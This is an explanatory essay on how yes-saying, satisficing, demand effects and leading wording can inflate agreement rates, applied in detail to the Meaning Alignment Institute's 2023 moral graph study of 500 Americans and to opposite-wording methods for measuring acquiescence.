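# Yes-saying, leading questions and AI paraphrase as sources of apparent agreement about values

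## What an agreement rate measures and what can inflate it

An agreement rate is the share of participants who give the answer that the researchers count as agreement. Suppose participants read a short story about someone who used to live by value A and now lives by value B, and 80% say yes when asked whether this person became wiser. This could be because most people think B is the wiser value. But the rate alone doesn't rule out that the story persuaded some participants, that B was worded so broadly that nobody could object to it, or that some participants would also have said yes if the person had moved from B to A.

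The difference matters because some proposals for guiding artificial intelligence (AI) depend on values that people share, or would come to share. One of these, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would do so "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Convergence means that people who start from different values come to hold, or sincerely endorse, the same ones. If people's values would stay far apart however much they learned, the AI would have little to act on.

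Researchers cannot survey people who have learned everything relevant and reflected on it for years, but they can survey people as they are and look for movement in that direction. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) offers a network of values built from the judgements of 500 Americans as a more explicit alternative to Yudkowsky's scheme.

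Yudkowsky's standard for coherence is stricter than a headcount. The essay defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, which weakens when others strongly disagree or when the wishes are "muddled", meaning self-contradictory. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. A participant who would call both the move from A to B and the move from B to A wise has a muddled preference, but an agreement rate still counts this person as a full vote for B. Yudkowsky also wanted the whole attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, and inflated agreement rates would make such a failure harder to see.

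### How a participant arrives at "yes"

Take an invented survey item:

> When a friend asked for advice, Dana used to think first about what the rules say. Now Dana thinks first about what the friend needs. Did Dana become wiser? (Yes / No / Not sure)

Answering this question well takes effort. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, describe four steps: interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine the results into a judgement, and translate the judgement into one of the options offered. Before choosing, a careful participant would remember times when a rule served a friend better than sympathy did, and times when it served worse.

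Many participants **satisfice**, meaning they give a good-enough answer with little effort. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, made an early case that survey participants do this when a good answer would demand too much of them. In the weak form, participants go through all four steps carelessly and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In the strong form, they skip memory and judgement altogether and use the wording to find an answer that is easy to pick and defend. For example, a strong satisficer might notice the words "now" and "wiser" in the Dana item and click yes. Satisficers may also choose "not sure", which is another easy answer. Krosnick and Presser report that options of this kind attract people who know less about a topic and are less interested in it.

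**Acquiescence**, or yes-saying, is answering yes, agree or true whatever the statement says. Krosnick and Presser give the example of someone who agrees that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and also agrees that social conditions are mainly to blame. In one line of experiments, participants guessed which answer an experimenter was imagining, without hearing any statement, and chose "agree" much more often than "disagree". *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* classes acquiescence as a form of satisficing, a term that describes how much effort went into an answer rather than its direction. Krosnick and Presser also lean towards that explanation, but they mention two others, politeness and deference to people of higher status. A yes-sayer would approve of Dana's change and would just as readily approve of a reversed story in which Dana moves from needs to rules.

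**Social desirability bias** is a systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect others to judge it against a social norm (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025, *The Social Desirability Atlas*). If a participant privately trusts rules but says yes to the Dana item because they think trusting rules sounds cold, they would also say no to the reversed story. A reversed story can therefore expose yes-saying but leave social desirability bias hidden. Stantcheva (2023), in *How to Run Surveys*, expects less of this bias in online surveys, where no interviewer is present. Some probably remains even there because, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, people also shade their answers to protect their self-image, and anonymity doesn't prevent that.

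A **demand effect** is a change in answers caused by what participants think the researcher wants. The idea goes back to *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962). When Orne asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, whereas others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" who work out the study's purpose from cues and help it succeed, largely without being aware of it. The procedure itself can be a cue. On the Dana item, a participant might reason that researchers who write stories about personal change hope to hear about growth. Orne suspected that cues have the most influence when they suggest the study's purpose without making it obvious, because participants who plainly see what the experimenter expects may lean the other way to be honest.

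Stantcheva separates demand effects from yes-saying because a yes-saying participant need not know or care what the study is for. She adds that researchers usually worry about demand effects when they compare a treated group with an untreated one, but that the wish to please can also distort simple descriptive percentages, such as agreement rates.

Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the treatment effects. A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited. These findings are good reason not to attribute an 80% agreement rate mainly to eagerness to please, but they are less reassuring about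 agreement rates than about treatment effects, because a treatment effect is a difference between groups. If the wish to please adds ten points to the yes answers in both groups, the difference between them stays the same, but each group's agreement rate is ten points too high.

The last term, **leading question**, means a question worded to push people towards one answer, so it describes a fault in the wording rather than a habit of the participant. An obvious example is "Dana has finally learned to see what friends really need. Did Dana become wiser?" Most real ones are milder, but the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, warns that even small differences in wording can substantially change answers. A more balanced version would ask whether Dana's earlier approach is wiser, the later one is, or neither is. Stantcheva recommends the same kind of fix for yes/no questions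 in general, such as asking whether student loans "should or should not" be forgiven. Leading wording can also strengthen the other effects, because it gives satisficing participants a cue and shows cooperative ones what the researcher seems to expect.

### Four readings of the same 80%

Some of the people who say yes to the Dana item held the value before they opened the survey. If asked a week earlier how they advise their friends, they would have described paying attention to what the friend needs. Their answers are real evidence of a shared value, but not of convergence, because these people didn't change their views.

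Others trusted rules at first but changed their minds when given a reason to attend to needs. This is convergence, and it comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since learning of a new consideration is a small case of knowing more. Its worth depends on the reason. If an equally well-written story in favour of rules would have changed the same people's minds back, the survey has mostly measured how persuasive a story can be. Klingefjord and colleagues, whose participants read such stories, acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway participants.

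People can also sincerely agree with a statement that is too vague to tell them much about what to do. Two participants can both endorse thinking first about "what the friend needs" when a friend is in trouble, but if one believes the friend needs comfort and the other believes the friend needs a stern reminder of duty, they would give opposite advice. Klingefjord and colleagues raise this objection against Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that collected principles for an AI system from the public. One of the statements it identified as shared was "The AI should always do the right thing". It is hard to imagine anyone voting against that statement, or to say what an AI would do differently because of it.

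Some participants also say yes without regard to content, including pure yes-sayers and strong satisficers. People who answer to look good or to please the researcher fit this group less well, because they do read the item, sometimes closely. But they aren't reporting what they think about rules and needs either, so their answers are no better evidence of a shared value.

A single agreement rate can combine all four kinds of agreement. If 40 of every 100 participants already held the value, 15 changed their minds, 15 agreed to an empty phrase and 10 said yes regardless, the rate is 80%. It is also 80% if the numbers are 10, 5, 45 and 20, but there is a good deal of shared value in the first case and very little in the second.

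Yes-saying is unlikely to account for all of a very high agreement rate. Krosnick and Presser report on eight studies that compared agree/disagree questions with questions that set two views side by side. On average, the share of people who agreed with a claim was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view over an alternative. An effect of that size would raise agreement in an evenly divided public from 50% to 64%. For yes-saying alone to raise it to 80%, 60 of every 100 participants would have to say yes to anything, with the other 40 splitting equally. Vague wording can raise agreement all the way to 100%, because everybody can sincerely agree with a sentence that rules nothing out. When an agreement rate is very high, the text that participants agreed to is therefore probably the first thing to check.

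### Why a larger sample does not settle it

A researcher who doubts the 80% could ask more people, which would reduce random error, the scatter that comes from which people happened to take part. For a random sample of *n* participants, the standard error of a rate *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 500 participants, an 80% rate has a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50,000 participants, the margin falls to about a third of a point.

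Systematic bias pushes answers in one direction, and it stays the same size however many people answer. Suppose that 70% of the public think B the wiser value and that the way of asking adds ten points. The average squared error of the survey is then *b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *b* is the bias of 0.10, *p* is the inflated rate of 0.80 and *n* is the number of participants. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows, so a hundredfold increase from 500 to 50,000 participants reduces the typical error (the square root of the sum) only from 10.2 points to 10.0.

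Careless participants who choose between yes and no at random, as if by tossing a coin, pull any agreement rate towards 50%, and a larger sample does not correct this. If 90% of attentive participants say yes and a fifth of the sample answers at random, the agreement rate drops to 82%. Random answering therefore makes high agreement look lower than it is, and careless answers can inflate a high rate only if they lean towards yes.

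There is good evidence of such a lean. In seven studies that Krosnick and Presser summarise, an average of 22% of participants agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. Random slips alone would produce the two contradictions about equally often. Bursztyn and colleagues compared survey answers with independent measures of what people did, and found that social desirability also produces errors in one direction. In a study of business tax evasion in Uganda, 85% of those who had evaded tax did not admit it, whereas honest taxpayers seldom report evasion that never happened.

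That comparison works because tax evasion leaves evidence outside the survey. Nobody keeps a record of what a person values, so researchers can't check the Dana answers that way. Instead, they have to change how they ask, by reversing the story or balancing the question, and see whether they still get 80%.

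## The moral graph study: 500 Americans and a chatbot

The question about Dana imitates one that Klingefjord and two colleagues put to 500 Americans in 2023. All three belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, which works on building human values into AI systems and institutions. OpenAI funded the study, and Lowe, one of the three, worked at OpenAI for most of it. The first results came out in October 2023 in the institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, and the paper followed in March 2024.

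The researchers wanted to build what they call an alignment target, a body of data that developers could use to train a language model to behave well. They wanted the data to come from ordinary people, and deliberately chose topics that divide Americans. Their main finding is that people who disagree about abortion can still agree on what a chatbot should consider when someone asks about it. That is narrower than agreement about abortion itself, but it would still be useful if true, because a chatbot has to answer somehow.

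### From an opening message to a ranked list of values

Each participant first chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he sits at his computer instead of doing homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant then told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when it answers.

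The researchers instructed the chatbot to find a value in a narrow sense that they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value in this sense is a criterion that people use to make a choice and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what the person cherishes. When a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good it protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it.

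GPT-4 wrote a values card from the chat, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. About 97% of participants got a card, though some got an existing one that the software classed as a match for theirs. Participants then looked at six cards and selected the ones they thought wise to apply to their chosen question.

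Finally, each participant read three transition stories, which GPT-4 wrote as first-person accounts by someone who used to live by one card and now lives by another. In one, the narrator pushes through routines in the name of discipline and ends up exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and discovers that curiosity works better. The software chose stories close to the participant's own card, and the participant judged whether the narrator had become wiser. The median participant finished everything in 15 minutes.

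If enough participants approved of a move from one card to another in a given context, the researchers drew an edge between the two cards. The finished moral graph has 85 cards and 100 edges. To find the wisest cards for each context, they used PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a card *v* is

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/out(*u*),

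where the sum runs over every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, out(*u*) is the number of arrows that leave *u*, *N* is the number of cards, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. A card therefore scores well when arrows lead to it from other cards that score well. Suppose one arrow runs from B to A and another from A to D. A and D each have one arrow pointing at them, but D scores about 39% higher than A, because it also gains from the votes that put A above B.

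The two published accounts differ on several details of how votes became edges:

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on offer | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel concern, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Condition for an edge | Few votes for the opposite direction, and little spread in the answers | A majority says yes |
| Number of edges | 71 candidates with enough votes, 2 of them dropped over direction | 100 |
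| Conflicts left out | 2 of 71, or just under 3% | About 4% |

The researchers don't explain the differences. The answer options may differ only because the screen showed one set and the database stored another, but the difference affects what a yes means. A participant who thinks discipline and curiosity are both worthwhile can find a fitting answer among four options. With three, they have to say "no" or "not sure", or say yes to a story that at least sounds positive. The paper may report more edges because it includes pairs with fewer votes, since the 71 candidates included only pairs with enough votes to consider.

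The 2023 condition about spread uses entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer *i*. With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2 bits, when all four answers are equally common. This is a sensible way to screen out pairs that confused people, but yes-saying makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose 50% of participants say "wiser" and the rest split 20%, 15% and 15% over the other options, which gives an entropy of 1.79 bits. If a third of participants say "wiser" to any story and the others answer in the original proportions, entropy falls to 1.44 bits and the pair looks more settled than it is.

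### The case for real convergence

Klingefjord and colleagues think that much apparent disagreement about values is disagreement about slogans and policies. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives an example from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world say whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Some agree and some don't, but the survey has no question about what faith or science protects in their lives. The institute expects that answers to such a question would overlap much more.

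The researchers had a language model score each participant's opening message for ideology. The highest score went to someone who wrote, in response to the abortion question, that abortion was murder. After the interview, this person had a card about adhering to one's religion. The winning card in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the person's relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. Participants' ideology scores did not correlate with how well they thought the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, even though one might expect strongly ideological participants to feel that the chatbot had tried to convert them.

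This supports the researchers' view, but the correlation would also be missing if nearly everyone approved of nearly everything. When most answers are near the top of a scale, there is little variation for ideology to explain.

On this account, other conflicts disappear once people say when a value applies. A parent can favour curiosity when a child lacks motivation and another value when the child is in distress. Where a real conflict remains, the researchers look for a third value that balances the two. They searched their data for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, the Republican judged a third value C wiser than A, and the Democrat judged C wiser than B. The Meaning Alignment Institute says there are many such cases.

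The search can't show that those Republicans and Democrats would now live by C themselves, which would be convergence in the full sense. A match requires only one Republican and one Democrat, and they approved of different stories, one that leads from A to C and another that leads from B to C. If 60% of participants in each party said yes to every story they read, 36% of the possible pairs would match without anyone having thought about C. To show that the matches mean something, the researchers would have to compare them with the number of pairs in which at least one participant said no.

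The stories are also about somebody else, so a participant can believe that a fictional narrator grew wiser by giving up discipline for curiosity and still see no reason to do the same. The Meaning Alignment Institute's original design, which it described in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* in August 2023, would have come closer to testing convergence, because it would have had participants say whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had put forward.

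Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph is coherent. If participants put B above A, C above B and then A above C, the edges would form a cycle and nobody could say which value was wisest. The researchers found only one small cycle and left its edges out. But the graph has so few edges that it would probably contain only a handful of cycles even if participants had chosen every direction by tossing a coin. Connecting 85 cards takes 84 edges, which leaves 16 that could close a loop, or a few more if the graph falls into separate pieces. Three edges around a triangle form a cycle in only 2 of their 8 possible arrangements, and longer loops do so less often. Yes-saying could also produce a graph with few cycles if GPT-4 ranked values consistently and wrote its stories to match.

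The small number of contested pairs is better evidence. The institute had chosen topics for their divisiveness, yet it dropped only 2 of 71 candidates because participants disagreed about the direction. In one example, according to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants agreed that neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment was better than the other, although they did put curiosity above discipline. If participants read a story about the first pair, their refusal to approve it is hard to explain by blanket yes-saying.

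The researchers also argue that the graph brings expert knowledge to the top. They identified 60 chats in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. These participants expressed 20 values, most commonly "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the chats, or about 13 people. As more votes came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. One card from about 13 people is weak evidence for the claim, and PageRank would also raise a card simply because GPT-4 wrote many persuasive stories that ended with it.

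The process is designed to produce some of the agreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that the model-written text on the cards makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. If a participant starts with a "bad value" such as white supremacy, the chatbot is supposed to look for a more relatable motive, such as "protecting my community". The institute reasonably asks that the participant endorse the result, but a wish to protect one's community is as open to conflicting readings as "what the friend needs" in the Dana example. The institute also says that its process filters out questions about who should win and who should lose, and that the process should not decide them. The study is therefore evidence about the disagreements that remain, which may be the easier ones.

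### Two figures of 89%

In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as agreement. 70.3% said they had learned something about other participants' values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute summarises this last result as respect for people "across the political divide", but it describes the question itself as being about other participants in general.

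The other figure of 89% is harder to interpret, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the section on legitimacy, they write that each participant saw their own card with two neighbours from the graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise. Participants were asked whether their card had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. In an appendix, the researchers refer back to this result but write that 89% of participants whose card had lost to a wiser one endorsed the winner ahead of their own.

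Endorsing another value ahead of one's own would be strong evidence of convergence, but accepting a card's position as fair is mainly evidence of good will towards the process. Someone whose candidate loses an election can think the count was fair and still prefer that candidate. The description in terms of fairness is probably the safer one to rely on, because it is more detailed and includes what participants saw and what they had to judge.

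The difference matters for two of the researchers' arguments. PageRank credits D with votes that put A above B, which makes sense only if people who favour A would accept D as wiser still. The researchers cite this same survey result as evidence that people would, at least over one step. They also cite participants' endorsement of wiser values as a reason to hope that humans could one day check the moral reasoning of an AI far more capable than themselves. Participants who merely thought their card's place was fair provide little support for either argument.

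### About fifteen votes per edge

The study had 500 participants with three stories each, so it collected at most 1,500 votes. That is an average of 15 votes for each of the 100 edges, and the true average must be somewhat lower because some votes went to pairs that never became edges. If the public is evenly divided, the 95% margin of error for 15 votes is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/15), or about 25 percentage points either way. Even if all 1,500 votes had gone to the 71 candidates in the 2023 report, each would have had about 21 votes and a margin of 21 points.

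So the sample size of 500 is a poor guide to how reliable any one edge is. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether curiosity is wiser than discipline. By chance alone, a majority of 15 participants would approve of the story half the time. If yes-saying raises each participant's chance of a yes to 64%, in line with Krosnick and Presser's average, a majority would approve 87% of the time. If a bare majority is enough for an edge, as in the 2024 paper, that much yes-saying would usually produce one even though the public is evenly split.

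The 2023 condition is harder to satisfy in this way. At a yes rate of 64%, about five of the 15 participants would not approve. If most of those five thought the narrator had become less wise, the institute would presumably have dropped the pair, since it discarded edges when a substantial minority took the opposite view. It dropped only two pairs for this reason. An evenly divided public with an average tendency to say yes should have produced many more contested pairs, unless the doubters mostly chose "unrelated" or "unsure". More likely, participants really did agree, or the stories or the wording of the cards swayed them. We can't tell which from the number of contested pairs.

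The small number of votes per edge is less of a problem for the study's overall pattern. All 1,500 votes together would estimate the share of yes answers to within about 3 percentage points, or slightly more because each participant voted three times. However, Klingefjord and colleagues count edges and do not report this overall share.

### Picking cards from other people's questions

The six-card step tested whether values from one situation apply in another. A participant who had chosen the abortion question saw cards from people who had also chosen it, mixed with cards from the parenting and weapons questions. If the values were tied to their original question, participants should have picked cards from their own question more often. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the others.

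Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise. Another possible explanation is that participants paid little attention to what the cards said. Someone who ticks two or three boxes at random will also pick cards from all three questions equally often.

The way the software chose the six cards weakens both conclusions. It first collected the 12 cards with the highest share of votes so far and the 12 newest ones, then showed the participant the six closest in meaning to their own card. A card from the parenting question therefore reached someone who had chosen the abortion question only if it resembled what that person had just said in the chat. A participant who wants ChatGPT to help people think for themselves would naturally pick a parenting card about encouraging independent thought, without being careless. But the result then shows only that the most similar cards carry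 over to another question.

The match between the two percentages is also imprecise. Six cards for each of 500 participants gave about 3,000 chances to pick a card. If half of those cards came from other questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so a modest preference for cards from a participant's own question could have gone undetected.

The result is mildly reassuring about yes-saying. Participants left about 62% of the cards unpicked, or nearly four of the six, even though all six resembled their own. People who approve of whatever they see would have picked far more. This is good evidence against indiscriminate approval in this step, but weaker evidence about the votes that created the edges, because participants cast those votes by answering yes or no to a single story. Someone in a hurry can pick the first two acceptable cards from a list and move on, but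 the same hurry may produce a yes when the screen shows only a pleasant story about personal growth.

### The comparison with pol.is

The researchers also ran two control studies, each with 300 participants, on pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One repeated the public consultation behind Collective Constitutional AI and started from 25 of its statements. The other used the abortion question and started from 25 opening messages from the moral graph study. Both groups then answered follow-up questions for comparison with the moral graph group, which gave higher ratings on every question the researchers considered relevant.

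Like the wish to please, yes-saying distorts a difference between groups less than it distorts a single figure such as 89.1%. If a share *a* of every group approves of everything and the others approve at a true rate *p*, the observed agreement rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. The difference between two groups is then (1 − *a*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂), so yes-saying that is equally common in both groups can hide a difference but cannot create one. With 20% yes-sayers, true rates of 80% and 60% would show up as 84% and 68%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

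The assumption that both groups were affected equally is plausible, since the researchers matched them to the same population, but it isn't guaranteed. Spending fifteen minutes with an attentive chatbot may leave people in a more generous mood than voting on strangers' statements does. The two procedures also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell whether participants preferred the interview, the cards or the stories.

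The comparison covers how people felt about the process, and it gives good reason to believe that participants liked the moral graph process better than pol.is. But none of the pol.is participants judged transition stories, so the votes that make up the graph have no control group.

### What has followed since 2023

In its first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, but its later work went mostly in other directions. A project list from the institute includes a large synthetic moral graph for training a language model, and describes the use of moral graphs in democratic disputes, such as San Francisco's housing policy, as unfunded. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to have crowdworkers evaluate a model trained on synthetic data, but the closing note on the grant gives no results. The institute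 also trained a small language model, *WiseLLama-8B*, on synthetic conversations about values. Synthetic data can't show whether people agree, though it may well improve a model.

In July 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a wider programme to align institutions, such as companies and markets, along with AI systems. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) set out the theory in *Full-Stack Alignment* and present the moral graph study as an early example of what they call thick models of value, which specify what counts as a value and how values are structured. They describe such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, from February 2026, discusses the character of Anthropic's Claude models and adds no data from participants.

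Edelman and colleagues also warn that when a description of someone's values comes out of a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what the person would have said unprompted from what the model suggested and the person accepted. They direct this at methods that record values as free text, and argue that values cards offer protection because they record what people attend to in their own choices. That may keep out slogans, but GPT-4 also wrote the cards and the stories in the 2023 moral graph study, and participants could accept those just as easily.

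No one appears to have repeated the study with new participants, or to have published the criticism that yes-saying or leading stories could have produced its edges. Other researchers could do part of the checking without new participants, because the Meaning Alignment Institute released data on participants' contributions with its first report. They could look for the overall agreement rate on the stories and for people who said yes to all three.

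## Opposite-worded questions: how much yes-saying adds

A participant who said yes to all three stories may be a yes-sayer, or may have liked all three. Researchers can't tell which from one person's answers, but they can use opposite-worded questions to find out how common yes-saying is in a group. They put a claim to a random half of the participants and its negation to the other half. If nobody says yes out of habit, the share who accept the claim should equal the share who reject its negation, apart from chance differences.

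Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They asked some participants whether it was true that "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others whether it was true that he "DID NOT". They randomized the version separately for each question, so everyone saw a mix. On 52 of the 53 questions, the original claim produced a higher estimate of belief than its negation did. For example, 64% said that the director of the FBI had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. The exception was a question about government planning of the 9/11 attacks, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they phrased its negation badly.

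Bad phrasing doesn't explain the other gaps. On the 35 questions that Hill and Roberts could reverse cleanly by adding or removing "not", the bias was, if anything, slightly larger. Paying participants for correct answers didn't remove it either. Hill and Roberts also looked at 28 published studies that surveyed people about false beliefs. In 27 of them, participants answered agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false questions, and none of the studies randomly negated its statements.

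### From two yes rates to a share of yes-sayers

Suppose that a share *y* of participants say yes to anything, and that a share *f* of the others believe the claim. The yes rate for the claim, *F*, and the yes rate for its negation, *R*, are then

*F* = *y* + (1 − *y*)*f*

*R* = *y* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *f*).

Adding the two lines gives *F* + *R* = 1 + *y*, so

*y* = *F* + *R* − 1.

Because the belief *f* drops out, a researcher can work out how common yes-saying is without knowing what anyone really thinks, which makes the method useful for studying values. If 60% say yes to a claim and 55% say yes to its negation, the rates add up to 115%, so 15% of participants are yes-sayers. Among the other 85%, sincere support for the claim is (60 − 15)/85, or about 53%.

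This works only if the negation is the opposite of the claim and yes-saying is equally common under both wordings. Hill and Roberts make a similar assumption in their correction and describe it as untested. Treating *f* as the whole group's opinion also assumes that yes-sayers, if they thought about the question, would divide in the same way as everyone else.

If some participants say no to everything, *y* is the share of yes-sayers minus the share of no-sayers. Krosnick and Presser summarise studies in which 22% of participants agreed with both a statement and its reversal and 10% disagreed with both, which implies a *y* of 12%. People who answer by tossing a coin don't affect *y*, because they add as many yes answers as no answers to each version. The gap may also include a bias towards whichever option comes first on the screen. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026)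 separates this from the bias towards the word "yes" in language models' answers.

If the question has a "not sure" option and a share *u* of participants choose it whichever version they see, *F* + *R* − 1 equals *y* − *u* instead of *y*. With 15% yes-sayers and 30% unsure, the result is −15%, which wrongly suggests that participants tend to say no. Counting each "not sure" as half a yes makes the formula give *y* again, as long as both versions leave the same share of people unsure.

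In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) tested whether a "not sure" option would also reduce yes-saying by giving people with no opinion another answer to choose. They offered the option to a randomly chosen group of participants. On the better of their two survey panels, the gap between the wordings was largest when "not sure" was available.

### Fourteen miscoded participants

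Cruz and his two colleagues had started by rechecking the 2023 results. Hill and Roberts had reported that yes-saying was more common among less educated participants, in line with decades of earlier research. But the company that ran their December 2020 survey had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 participants as −3105, its code for "none of the above". The analysis treated education as a number on an eight-step scale, so these 14 people ranked more than 3,000 steps below everyone else, and they largely determined the result.

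Without them, the relationship reversed, and yes-saying rose with education. It was most common among people who reported a postgraduate degree. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction, in which they called the new result surprising. Their main finding, that yes-saying inflates estimates of belief, did not change.

Cruz and colleagues considered three explanations for the reversal. Some participants might claim degrees they don't have and click through the survey carelessly. Educated people might half-remember a controversy and defer to the researchers on the details. Or they might be reluctant to admit that they aren't sure. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment on the original platform, Lucid, which Cint had bought in 2021. They also ran it on the Bovitz–Forthright panel, which has a better record for answer quality. There they could compare each person's stated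 education with the panel's own records.

| Survey | Participants | Average yes-saying | Change per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Roberts, Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Cruz and colleagues, Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Cruz and colleagues, Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | No clear change |

The first row has fewer than 2,055 participants because the original analysis left out people who didn't identify with a party.

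The odd education pattern reappeared on Lucid/Cint but not on Bovitz. The same happened with a new question about the 2024 rumour that people in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. The two wordings produced answers nearly 25 points apart among Lucid/Cint participants who claimed a postgraduate degree, but made no significant difference at any level of education on Bovitz. Careless or dishonest participants are a better explanation than educated people deferring to the researchers over half-forgotten details. Deference should have had a weaker effect on such a recent and famous story, and the effect should have appeared on both panels. Few people have a postgraduate degree, so even a few false claims can distort the results for that group.

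The averages matter more than the education pattern when interpreting an agreement rate. The two 2025 surveys asked the same questions in the same month, but one panel showed less than half as much yes-saying as the other. Some of what looks like a general human tendency to agree therefore probably comes from particular survey platforms. The 4.9 points of yes-saying in the lower panel are a small effect, but chance can't explain them, given that more than 3,000 participants answered about 20 questions each.

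### Why attention checks did not remove the problem

Many online surveys include attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them properly can answer. Hill and Roberts left out people who failed theirs, so their 14.7 points come only from people who passed.

Cruz and colleagues kept all participants in the analysis and compared them by how well they did on three multiple-choice questions about a short text describing a local policy on stadium licences. For a Lucid/Cint participant of average education, the published coefficients imply yes-saying of roughly 17 points among those who passed none of these checks, 13 points among those who passed some and 9 points among those who passed all. On Bovitz, the figure for people who passed all the checks was about 5 points. Participants who passed more checks therefore showed less yes-saying, but even the best Lucid/Cint group showed nearly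 twice as much as its Bovitz counterpart. Keeping only people who passed every check would also remove most of the Lucid/Cint sample, since only about 41% did so.

An attention check shows only that somebody read one passage. A person can read every question carefully, have no idea whether the Clinton Foundation bought illegal arms, and still choose "true" because it seems the natural answer to a researcher's statement. Checks also do little against people who lie about themselves to qualify for paid surveys, since these people have a financial reason to spot and pass them.

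### What this does to a majority, and to 89%

In the 2024 account of the moral graph study, Klingefjord and colleagues draw an edge if a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than another. The yes rate reaches one half when *y* + (1 − *y*)*f* = 0.5, which means that the sincere support needed is

*f* = (0.5 − *y*)/(1 − *y*).

With *y* = 0.147, this is 0.353/0.853, or about 41%. A direction that most people would reject on reflection could therefore become an edge. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of yes-saying. It also gives the sincere support that would produce an observed yes rate of 89%, which is (0.89 − *y*)/(1 − *y*).

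| Share of yes-sayers | Sincere support needed for a 50% yes rate | Yes rate if the public is evenly divided | Sincere support behind an 89% yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (Bovitz) | 47% | 52% | 88% |
| 11.7% (Lucid/Cint) | 43% | 56% | 88% |
| 14.7% (original survey) | 41% | 57% | 87% |
| 42% (the FBI question) | 14% | 71% | 81% |

Hill and Roberts found an effect about half as strong as the one Krosnick and Presser report, although the two figures, 14.7 and 14 points, are almost the same. Krosnick and Presser compared a claim with a balanced question, and their 14 points raised support in an evenly divided public to 64%. The 14.7 points are the whole gap between a claim and its negation. In an evenly divided public, yes-saying creates half of that gap by raising support for the claim and the other half by lowering the number who reject the negation, so it shifts the answers to each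 wording by about 7 points.

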